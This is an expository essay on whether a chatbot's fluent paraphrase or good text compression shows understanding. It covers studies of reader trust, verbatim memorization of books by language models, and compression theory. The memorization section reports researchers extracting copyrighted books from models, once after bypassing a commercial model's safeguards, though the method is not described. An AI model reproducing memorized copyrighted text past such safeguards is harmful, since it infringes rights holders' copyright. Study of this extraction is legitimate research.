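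The students who read the easy paragraph used far more of their own words but were about as likely to distort the original. Some of the distortions were minor, and the two groups read different texts, so we should not make too much of the exact figures. Still, anyone who judged the students' understanding by how much they reworded the text would have rated the group with the easy paragraph much higher.

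The US Office of Research Integrity's *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices* notes that university professors, like students, copy more when a text is technical and hard to read. Copied phrasing can therefore warn readers that a human writer struggled with the source. A language model answering from its weights usually can't reproduce the source's wording, even when it has retained little about the subject, so its readers get no such warning.

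Readers also don't get the clumsy synonyms that gave away Gardiner's student. Unlike a thesaurus, a language model takes the surrounding sentence into account, so it seldom picks a word that sounds wrong.

### Fluent lectures

Smooth delivery can affect listeners much as fresh wording does. In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. The instructor spoke fluently without notes in one video and haltingly with notes in the other. Students who watched the fluent version rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, and thought they had learned more, but they had not learned significantly more.

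In a second experiment, the students could study a written script of the lecture after the video. The fluency of the delivery made no significant difference to how long they studied, although it did change what they believed about their learning. Those who had watched the fluent version might have been expected to stop sooner, since they presumably felt that they already knew the material.

These students were judging their own learning and the quality of the instructor, which is not quite the same as judging whether the instructor understood the concept. But the experiments show that people can mistake ease of delivery for something more valuable. Text from a chatbot is nearly always easy to read, so readers can infer very little about a particular answer from how easily it reads.

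### Whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people judge answers written by language models. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The questions came from academic multiple-choice tests and a trivia collection. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now.

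Steyvers and colleagues also measured each model's confidence. For the multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". The participants never saw these numbers.

They compared the two kinds of confidence by how likely each was to be higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one. The figures below are these probabilities, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect.

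| Questions and model | Participants | Their ratings | The model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 41 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM2 | 39 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 42 | 0.592 | 0.781 |

The participants did only slightly better than chance, although each model's probabilities were much more informative about which answers were right. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a reader has time to check the 10 that seem least trustworthy. Picking answers at random would catch one error on average. If confidence follows separate bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a reader with a score of 0.59 would catch between one and two errors, and a reader who could see probabilities as informative as GPT-3.5's would catch about three.

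The participants also trusted the answers too much overall, which is a separate problem. Someone who gave every answer a 60 percent chance of being right would be well calibrated if 60 percent were right, but could not tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants' ratings were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident. The choice of questions may have made this worse. Steyvers and colleagues chose them to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right, which may be less than participants expected.

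Self-reported knowledge of the subject did not seem to help. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable scored 0.600 with GPT-3.5, and the others scored 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33 percent of the time, and the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Following the model was therefore sensible for people who knew little about the subject, but they were too confident in the result.

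### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

Steyvers and colleagues deliberately varied the explanations they showed to another 179 participants. The model's answers were worded with low, medium or high confidence and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Longer explanations made people more confident. The evidence was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25 for long explanations over short ones (the results were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it didn't) and over 100 for short explanations over none. But the extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, a task on which they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

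In this experiment, longer text made answers seem more reliable to participants but didn't improve their judgment. A reader can use an explanation to judge an answer by looking for a step that doesn't follow, but most participants probably knew too little to do that with a question on, say, physics. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that they relied on simple features such as length instead.

Participants gave much lower ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to those that began with "I am sure". To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the two matched. An unsure answer, for example, counted only if the model's probability was low. On these ratings, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that guessed a forgotten birthday would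 probably mislead fewer people if it added a warning.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models sound surer than their probabilities justify, though they tested neither. One is that developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations. If so, this training encourages the length and detail that readers mistake for reliability. The other is that a model first generates an answer and then the text most likely to follow it, which is usually a defence of that answer.

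Their figures do not apply directly to the chatbots of late 2026, which make fewer factual errors and, in some cases, decline to answer much more often. A reader who trusts everything these chatbots say will therefore be wrong less often than the participants were. But the score for telling right answers from wrong ones does not depend on how many answers are wrong, and it improves only if the remaining errors look different from the correct answers.

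### True answers and understanding

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants whether an answer was true, while Chiang's argument is about the step from a good restatement to the belief that a chatbot understands its subject. Misjudging whether an answer is true and misjudging whether the chatbot understands the subject are separate errors, and a reader can make either one without the other. An economist may understand an oil crisis very well but misremember its year, and a student may correctly reword the sentence about interest rates without understanding it at all.

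One test question was about what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5 chose this answer, and when the researchers told it to sound sure, it explained that carts that stick together move at the same final velocity. When they told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

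GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer both times, but its reasoning was sound or absurd depending on how confident the researchers wanted it to seem. The sound explanation was therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looked. This one case can't show that GPT-3.5 had no grasp of collisions, since a person told to express doubt might also say something silly.

Researchers could test Chiang's claim directly by showing readers the same content once as a quotation and once as a paraphrase, and asking each time how well the writer understands it. If Chiang is right, readers should rate the paraphrase higher even when they consider both versions equally true. Steyvers and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their results support the general point that readers respond to superficial features, but not Chiang's specific claim about rewording.

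As chatbots become more accurate, the first error will become less common and the second may become more common. Readers who check the answers of a model as accurate as Gemini 4 Carbon will find nearly all of them true, and many will conclude that the model understands its subject. They can catch a wrong date by checking an encyclopedia, but a reworded copy of the encyclopedia's own article would pass the same check, so a correct explanation doesn't show whether the model understands the subject.

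## When language models quote word for word

Chiang says in his fourth step that ChatGPT paraphrases because it no longer has the wording of most web pages. The storage figures support this for most text, but there are exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its weights.

Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. The more text a chatbot can reproduce this way, the less we can assume that it paraphrases because it can't quote.

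### Measuring memorization

The usual test splits a passage from the training text into an opening, often 50 tokens long, and a continuation of another 50. Researchers give the model the opening and check whether it produces the exact continuation. Older studies had the model write one continuation, always choosing the most probable token, and recorded a hit or a miss. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the probability of the exact continuation:

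p = p(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉).

To do this, a program runs the model over the whole passage once and reads off the probability of each actual token, as it would to calculate the training loss. The model doesn't have to generate any text.

A product of fifty probabilities is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1. The last row of the table uses the rate Greene measured for Qwen3-14B on news articles, which the model had not memorized.

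| Typical probability per token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 1.5 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 7.6 bits |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | 10 bits |
| 0.14 | about 10⁻⁴² | 140 bits |

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if random sampling would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts on average.

Tests that require an exact match miss some memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model had a 0.143 probability of continuing one passage exactly, and probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067 of writing two almost identical versions. It would therefore write one of the three more than a third of the time. The older exact-match test would have missed this passage because the most probable version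 was slightly wrong. Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training text, on Wikipedia passages. They counted 1.42 percent of the passages as memorized if the copy had to be exact and 2.57 percent if it could differ slightly.

### Memory or good prediction

A model can also produce the right continuation without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and then states the 31-digit answer. A model that reproduces the answer may have memorized it or may have done the multiplication.

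They separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. For ordinary text, this is a large model trained on a much bigger collection. The amount of a passage x that the first model has memorized is

memorized bits = log₂ (p_model(x) / p_reference(x)),

or zero if the reference model predicts the passage better. If a passage has a surprisal of 140 bits under the reference model and 20 under the model being tested, that model has memorized 120 bits of it. If both can work out 2¹⁰⁰, the answer adds nothing. One drawback is that a Bible verse which both models know by heart also adds nothing, although each has memorized it.

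Researchers can avoid needing a reference model by inventing a language. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) used 60 made-up words in six classes of ten. Every sentence had one word from each of five classes in a fixed order, with a word from the sixth class at the beginning or the end. Encoding a sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.4 bits, for a model that has learned none of this grammar, and 6 × log₂ 10 + 1, or 20.9 bits, for one that has learned it perfectly. If a training sentence takes fewer than 20.9 bits, the model must have stored something about that particular sentence.

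At first, their models improved equally on training sentences and new ones, approaching 20.9 bits on both. As training continued, the larger models went below 20.9 bits on the training sentences and got worse on the new ones. This is the reverse of the order Morris and colleagues described, in which models memorize until they are full and then generalize. The experiments used tiny models and an artificial language, so they don't show which order is typical of large models.

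Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text and 5,000 similar ones from entries dated after its training data ended. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model got 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the later ones exactly right. Good prediction could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74 percent and at most 0.04 percent, so a match of that length is strong evidence of memorization.

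In the same comparison, the chatbot version of OLMo 2, when asked to repeat passages, repeated new text as reliably as training text. Copying from the prompt is therefore not evidence that a model has memorized the passage.

### Two novels in the same training text

In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several companies had used for training. They tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone.

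Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. Only about 0.6 percent of random Books3 passages counted as extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, but the share varied enormously between books. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books for training. Each figure is the percentage of the book covered by continuations that the model reproduces exactly with at least the given probability. All three models' training text included Books3.

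| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

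These figures come from tests where the model was given the true opening of each short passage, so they don't prove that a model could write out a whole book. To test that, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the first line of *Harry Potter*, and had it continue from its own output. Their program supplied the chapter headings, and the model produced the rest of the 304 pages without further help. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result scored 0.992, and most of the differences were in formatting or spelling.

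To check for false alarms, the researchers also tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The researchers' threshold of 0.001 is therefore very cautious, and the true amount of memorization is almost certainly higher than they report.

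The amount of text extracted also depended on how much of the book the model was given. About 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* counted as extracted from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token openings. A model that fails to continue a passage word for word from a short opening may still have kept most of the passage's wording.

### Why repeated passages survive

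Training keeps whatever lowers the average surprisal most, so it favors repeated passages. A typical 50-token passage takes 140 bits to store. Storing it saves at most 140 bits if the passage occurs once in the training text, but up to 140,000 if it occurs a thousand times.

Training makes a model more likely to quote repeated passages word for word, though it doesn't count copies. Each time a passage comes up, training adjusts the model to predict it better. Adjustments for other text can undo these changes if the passage never recurs, but each new copy strengthens them.

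A model called Phi 4 provides good evidence for the effect of repetition. Its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those passages were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which appear all over the Web. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which both contain famous quotations.

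Morris and colleagues found the reverse with web text after removing all duplicates. As they added more training text, their models got worse at reproducing it, until they did almost no better than with text the models had never seen. This result fits the arithmetic, though Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that the comparison doesn't allow for near-duplicates, which could make supposedly new text familiar to the models.

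Total capacity can't explain which books a model memorizes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could store about 31.5 gigabytes. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, which would compress to around 20 kilobytes at the rate Greene measured for news. Even if fiction took twice as many bits, the model would have room for about 750,000 novels of that length, several times the number of books in Books3. But everything else the model learns needs space too. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, warn that people can easily mistake the 3.6 figure for a general fact about language models.

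Repetition doesn't fully explain memorization either. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist* by the 0.001 threshold, compared with only 4 and 6 percent for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer Llama models had generally memorized more than older ones of the same size. Companies differ in which texts they include, how many duplicates they remove and how long they train their models, and outsiders rarely know enough about these choices to say which one made the difference.

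Lemley and Cooper also describe giving Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*. It continued with a fluent first-person story that had something of the book's manner but was not Kadrey's text. The narrator was called James Stark and said that friends called him Sandman Slim. Both are names of the book's hero, and neither was in the prompt. This is much like the lossy compression Chiang describes, though the same weights hold *Harry Potter* almost losslessly.

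Lemley and Cooper therefore accept the blurry JPEG as a description of how training can keep broad patterns, but not of everything a model stores. They quote an earlier refinement by Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry". An ordinary JPEG also loses more detail in some areas than in others, but it would be unusual for one face to stay perfectly sharp while almost everything else was smeared.

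### Stored wording that rarely appears

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a model can keep much of a passage's wording and still almost never write the passage out. They compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training text with books the same authors published after the training data ended. They removed quotations from older works, such as lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a later *Hunger Games* novel. Then, for each pair, they found the highest probability of any 50-token continuation in the newer book and treated it as the upper limit of ordinary prediction.

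For *The Da Vinci Code*, this limit was 10⁻²¹, and continuations above it covered 68.5 percent of the book. Continuations likely to appear within 100,000 random attempts covered only 12.3 percent. Near the limit, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of getting the exact words, which at a thousand attempts a second would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

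A continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has a residual of about 70 bits, which a decoder would need to restore the exact wording. The model still predicts this continuation better than anything in the newer book, so it has evidently kept some of the wording. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* lies between the two thresholds. A chatbot that sampled from this model would nearly always paraphrase those pages, even though their wording has had a measurable effect on the weights.

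The commercial chatbots of 2025 had memorized books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models. They recovered 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3, without bypassing any safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced entire books nearly verbatim, in one case scoring 95.8 percent, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and scored 4.0 percent in the example they give. This low score doesn't show how much GPT-4.1 had memorized, because a model that refuses to continue produces little of a text even if it has memorized it.

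Courts have begun to consider whether memorized text counts as a copy. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, the German music rights society. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT gave out large parts of song lyrics verbatim in response to simple requests. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ruled that both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in its answers were reproductions under copyright law. The court dismissed a separate claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong people. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the German music site laut.de.

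Developers thus have legal reasons to prevent their products from quoting. Lemley and Cooper point out that companies usually surround a model with other software, including filters that check its output. Such a filter can block a memorized passage without changing the model's weights. A filtered chatbot could therefore paraphrase a text that its model has memorized.

Filtering also makes paraphrase even weaker evidence of understanding. The earlier calculation gave a likelihood ratio of 1.06 for a system that could rarely quote. If a filter blocked every quotation and the chatbot always paraphrased instead, it would paraphrase whether or not it understood the subject, so the ratio would be exactly 1. A good summary of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* from such a chatbot would not show that the model had lost Rowling's sentences, and its use of different words would not be evidence that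 it understood the plot.

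## Whether compressing text well means understanding it

A model that has memorized *Harry Potter* can compress the book to almost nothing without understanding the plot. With other texts, memorizing doesn't help, and a model can compress them well only by understanding them. Arithmetic is a convenient example because we can count exactly how many bits understanding it saves. Chiang uses a similar example in the essay.

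### A million sums

Suppose a computer writes a file of a million lines such as 40718+93265=133983. It picks both numbers at random from 00000 to 99999 and writes every answer with six digits. Each line takes 19 bytes, or 152 bits, including the line break, so the file is 19 megabytes.

No coder can predict the two numbers to be added, so they take 2 × log₂ 100,000, or about 33.2 bits a line. A coder that can't add may still have learned that every answer lies between 0 and 199,998 and that answers near the middle are the most common, in which case it needs about 17.3 bits for each answer. A coder that can add gives the right answer a probability of 1 and needs no bits for it.

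| What the coder has learned | Bits per answer | Bits per line | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layout and the usual size of the answers | 17.3 | 50.5 | 6.3 MB |
| Also how to work out the last digit | 14.0 | 47.2 | 5.9 MB |
| How to add | 0 | 33.2 | 4.2 MB |

A program for addition takes a few hundred bytes at most, which hardly changes these totals. Storing the million answers inside the program would take 17.3 million bits, exactly as many as storing them would save. A lossless coder can therefore reach 4.2 megabytes only if its program can calculate sums.

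A lossy coder can reach 4.2 megabytes without computing the answers. It drops them, and its decoder replaces each with a random number of about the right size. The restored file looks like a list of sums, but only about seven of the million answers are correct. A small compressed file is therefore evidence of arithmetic only if the decoder can restore the right answers.

Even in the lossless case, arithmetic accounts for a small part of the saving. The coder that can add saves about 119 bits a line compared with the raw file. About 101 of those bits come from the layout, such as the plus sign always being the sixth character, and only 17 come from addition. A program that can't do arithmetic can still compress the file to a third of its size.

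### The case for lossless scores

Hutter's Human Knowledge Compression Contest is based on the assumption that compressing text of any kind well requires understanding it, as compressing sums does. It offers a nominal 500,000 euros for compressing enwik9, a gigabyte of Wikipedia text, and beating the record by 1% wins 1% of the money. On the contest's page, Hutter gives the example of a thousand digits that begin 14159. They look random to most people, but someone who recognizes them as digits of π can replace them with a short program and predict the next one.

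His example for ordinary language is a Wikipedia passage about markup languages with twelve words missing. A person who knows no English might guess that the gap before "documents" is "HTML" or "XML", because both appear before that word elsewhere in the passage. A reader who can count will fill the gap before "types" with "two", because the passage then lists two types. An expert might guess that the first gap is "SGML", an older markup language. Readers who understand more can fill more gaps, and a compressor with the same abilities would need fewer bits for those words.

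Mahoney argues that perfect text compression would be enough to pass the Turing test. Let P(s) be the probability that people would write the text s. A machine that could calculate P(s) for every text could respond to a judge's question q by picking each answer a with probability

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. Its answers would then have the same distribution as a person's, and the judge could not tell the two apart.

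Perfect compression is harder than passing the Turing test. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney points out that a machine could convince the judge by always giving the most typical answer. To compress perfectly, it would also have to give the right probabilities to all the less typical answers, since people sometimes write them.

Mahoney tested seven compression programs of the 1990s on *Alice in Wonderland* and a Thomas Hardy novel. He then swapped pairs of letters, words or phrases in the novels, which disrupted their spelling, grammar or meaning but left their length and information content unchanged. Programs that compressed the original text better generally had a larger drop in compression when the grammar or meaning was disrupted, so they had evidently used more of both. The best program needed 1.94 bits per character for the Hardy novel.

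In the mid-20th century, Claude Shannon estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, based on experiments in which people guessed the next letter. Mahoney's estimate was about 1 bit, which no program had reached when he last revised his argument in 2009. Qwen3-14B reaches 0.60 bits per byte on recent news, at the bottom of Shannon's range, even though the news includes capitals and punctuation, which Shannon left out. Mahoney expected that a program able to predict text as well as people do would solve the problem of building a language model. He was largely right, since models that predict this well can hold a conversation and answer questions on most subjects.

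But a model can compress text well on average and still lack a particular ability. Suppose a gigabyte of text includes 10,000 sums like the ones above. At 0.60 bits per byte, the whole text compresses to 600 million bits, and being able to add saves 173,000 bits, or 0.03 percent. A model that can't add could easily make up the difference by predicting commas slightly better.

Hutter sums up his position as "Lossless compression implies AI, but lossy compression doesn't." The first half can apply only to extremely good compression, since gzip is also lossless and isn't intelligent. The second half fits the million sums, where a lossy coder reached the same file size by making up the answers. It is less convincing if a judge allows changes to the layout but insists on correct answers, because that would show whether a coder could add just as reliably as a lossless test.

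Mahoney writes that a lossy compressor able to restate ideas in different words would be a powerful demonstration of AI. His objections to a lossy contest are practical, such as the need for human judges.

Hutter also doubts that anyone can decide in advance which details are noise. Typists who confuse y and z may be using different national keyboards, on which those two keys are swapped. If such mistakes are more common in articles about certain countries, a compressor that finds this connection will compress the text better. A lossy compressor that corrected the spelling would discard the evidence of the connection.

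### The charge for model size

Hutter's contest counts the decompression program as part of the compressed file. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the writer Gwern objects that this rule excludes the models that work, because a large model adds more to the file than it saves on one gigabyte of text. The contest also limits entrants to roughly one processor core and ten gigabytes of memory. Gwern considers the theory sound but thinks the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years.

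Hutter replies that large models may only seem better because their training text included the test text. He suggests that entrants submit an untrained network that learns as it decompresses, a method called prequential coding. But huge networks trained this way are too slow for the contest's time limit.

Gwern would stop counting a model's size against its score and would test models on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants would submit finished models, and the organizers would measure how well each one predicted the changes people made to Wikipedia over the following month or year. Every entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only by improving on them. Greene's measurements on 2026 news match part of this plan, because the Qwen3 models predate the articles.

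Testing on new text protects well against memorized answers, but a coder can still do well on it by using a large lookup table unless the coder's size is counted. A table of the sums of all ten billion possible pairs of five-digit numbers would take up about 22 gigabytes, less than the weights of Qwen3-14B. A coder with this table would compress any new file of such sums as well as a coder that could add. With the table's size included, it would use 22 gigabytes to save about 2 megabytes. Organizers who did not want to count size could use longer numbers instead, because a table for ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries.

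### Learning as forgetting

Hutter worries that lossy compression throws away something useful. Conklin and colleagues instead emphasize that a model learns by discarding whatever does not help it predict. On their account, the best representation minimizes I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z), a quantity from information bottleneck theory. A larger β puts more weight on prediction.

The sums show what this means. Let X be the two numbers, Y their sum and Z what a model retains of X.

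| What Z retains | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | 33.2 bits | 17.3 bits | 0.52 |
| Only their sum | 17.3 bits | 17.3 bits | 1 |
| Only whether the sum is odd or even | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

For any β above 1, keeping only the sum gives the lowest value of the three. The other 15.9 bits specify which pair of numbers produced the sum, and a model can discard them without predicting the answer any less accurately.

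This is compatible with lossless coding because a decoder has already written down both numbers by the time it reaches the answer, so the model inside it can discard them without damaging the file. Hutter scores the length of the code, whereas Conklin and colleagues study what the model retains internally as it makes each prediction.

They call the ratio in the last column optimality. It can't exceed 1, because Z can only contain information about the output that it got from the input. The last two rows show its weakness as a measure of understanding. Knowing whether the answer is odd or even is enough for a perfect ratio, but barely helps in finding the answer.

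Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large language model, so Conklin and colleagues estimated them. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each model, recorded its internal vectors (the lists of numbers that represent the text at each step), and estimated how the vectors were spread over a fixed set of random directions. If the vectors for one token cluster more tightly than vectors in general, they carry information about that token.

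The researchers compared three measures of 47 open models, from six families, with the models' average results on six benchmarks. Information about the output alone barely correlated with performance (rank correlation 0.08). Models with less information about the input tended to do better (−0.38). Optimality was the best predictor (0.52), accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the models' rankings. It predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following precise instructions.

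Better models also devoted less of their information to the current token and more to the few tokens before it. The strongest predictor of performance (0.76) was how well a model's representations distinguished answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. These are correlations across finished models, so they don't show that better compression causes better performance. Good training text and plenty of computing power might produce both.

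Researchers have disputed the theory behind these measurements for years. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that a network first gains information about the output and then discards irrelevant information about the input, and that this second phase helps it generalize. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found both phases in small networks that recognized handwritten digits. According to Conklin and colleagues, Andrew Saxe's group later showed that the second phase could depend on which mathematical function the artificial neurons used. Ziv Goldfeld's group found that networks did not necessarily need compression to generalize.

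Part of the difficulty is measuring how much information a network loses. A network usually calculates Z from the input X by a fixed rule, and with precise enough numbers, almost any two inputs produce different values of Z. Z therefore identifies the input, and no information has been lost. Researchers can measure a loss only by treating nearby values of Z as the same, and its size depends on how coarsely they group them. Conklin and colleagues accept that their figures are not the true entropies and use them only to compare models on the same text.

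In their own results, the OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters went through both phases, but the one with 1 billion did not. After the first phase, it oscillated and drifted slowly away from the optimum. They suggest that a model may need a certain size before it can compress text of a given complexity. If so, only larger models forget in this way, and a language model can learn without doing so.

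### Three philosophical accounts

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put the strongest view of the connection between compression and understanding in a slogan, "comprehension is compression." According to Queloz and Beckmann, Daniel Wilkenfeld brought this idea into the philosophy of understanding in 2018. On Wilkenfeld's account, people understand something to the extent that they have a compact representation of it and can get useful information from that representation. For example, a child can memorize the rule for addition in a few weeks and use it to work out billions of answers.

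Queloz and Beckmann agree that compression and understanding are closely connected but deny that they are the same. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler condensed those records into three laws. A stenographer could also have made Brahe's catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand, but unlike Kepler's laws, the shorthand would not allow an astronomer to calculate where Venus will be next month.

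They define understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a subject depend on each other. Such a model makes the subject more predictable, and what the model can predict doesn't need to be stored separately. Compression is thus a consequence of understanding, or, in their phrase, its "representational shadow".

A natural objection is that a zip program compresses text without understanding anything. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program exploits real structure, namely repeated strings and frequent symbols, but that this structure has little to do with what the text is about. The stenographer likewise exploits patterns in Brahe's notation, not in the motion of the planets. So the useful question about a language model is whether its compression depends on the structure of the world or on the structure of the words people use to describe it.

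The million sums contain both kinds of structure. Learning the layout is like the stenographer's work, and learning to add is like Kepler's. Learning the layout saves almost six times as many bits as learning to add, so how much a program compresses the sums is a poor guide to which kind of structure it has found.

A shorter description can even be harder to understand. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives with a single one, ↑, which means "not both". But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. A two-part code reflects this because it counts the length of both the rules and the statements. Queloz and Beckmann add that discovering the single connective was still an advance in understanding logic itself, as distinct from whatever the statements are about.

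They also doubt that a good predictor's understanding has to resemble ours. People try to reduce a subject to a few principles partly because they have to explain it to others. Training puts no such pressure on a language model. The likely result is what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to summarize.

Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that compression is necessary for understanding, because a system that merely stores its examples has found no regularity in them. But it isn't sufficient, because the regularity may hold only in those examples. Image classifiers, for instance, sometimes rely on the background of a photograph. A program that identified cows by the grass around them would compress the labels of most farm photographs well, but it would fail on a cow on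 a beach.

Freeborn therefore requires more than compression. A system must contain a model that tracks the property in question without memorizing it, and the parts of the model must have a stable connection to the parts of the real thing. The system must also be able to derive its predictions from the model. Freeborn thinks neural networks often meet these conditions, but in a "fractured" way, with many rules that each work locally instead of a few that work everywhere.

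Freeborn sets language models aside for separate treatment because they raise two questions that people often confuse: whether a model understands how language works, and whether this gives it any understanding of what the language is about. Low loss on text is good evidence that a model understands how language works, but weaker evidence that it understands the subject matter, because it can save many bits by learning how people usually write about a subject.

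Wilkenfeld's view is the most favorable to language models, but even it requires useful information about the subject. On all three accounts, learning the rule for addition would count as understanding, but a program that had learned only the layout would not understand arithmetic. The accounts differ mainly on whether compression is itself understanding or a sign of something else.

### When training favors true statements

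Text can also be false. A model trained on horoscopes could compress them well by learning which traits astrologers assign to each star sign, but it would then understand astrology, not personality. Compression leads a model to the truth only if true statements are easier to compress than false ones.

This is plausible when errors are unrelated to each other. Suppose each sum in the file appears twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. If the wrong answers are random, each takes about 17 bits to store, however well the coder can add. If every wrong answer is exactly seven too high, the coder can learn this rule as easily as addition. It then needs only one bit per line, to record which rule the line follows, and favoring the true rule would not make the file any smaller.

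Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea by training small language models from scratch. The main training text contained 5,000 arithmetic and algebra problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem.

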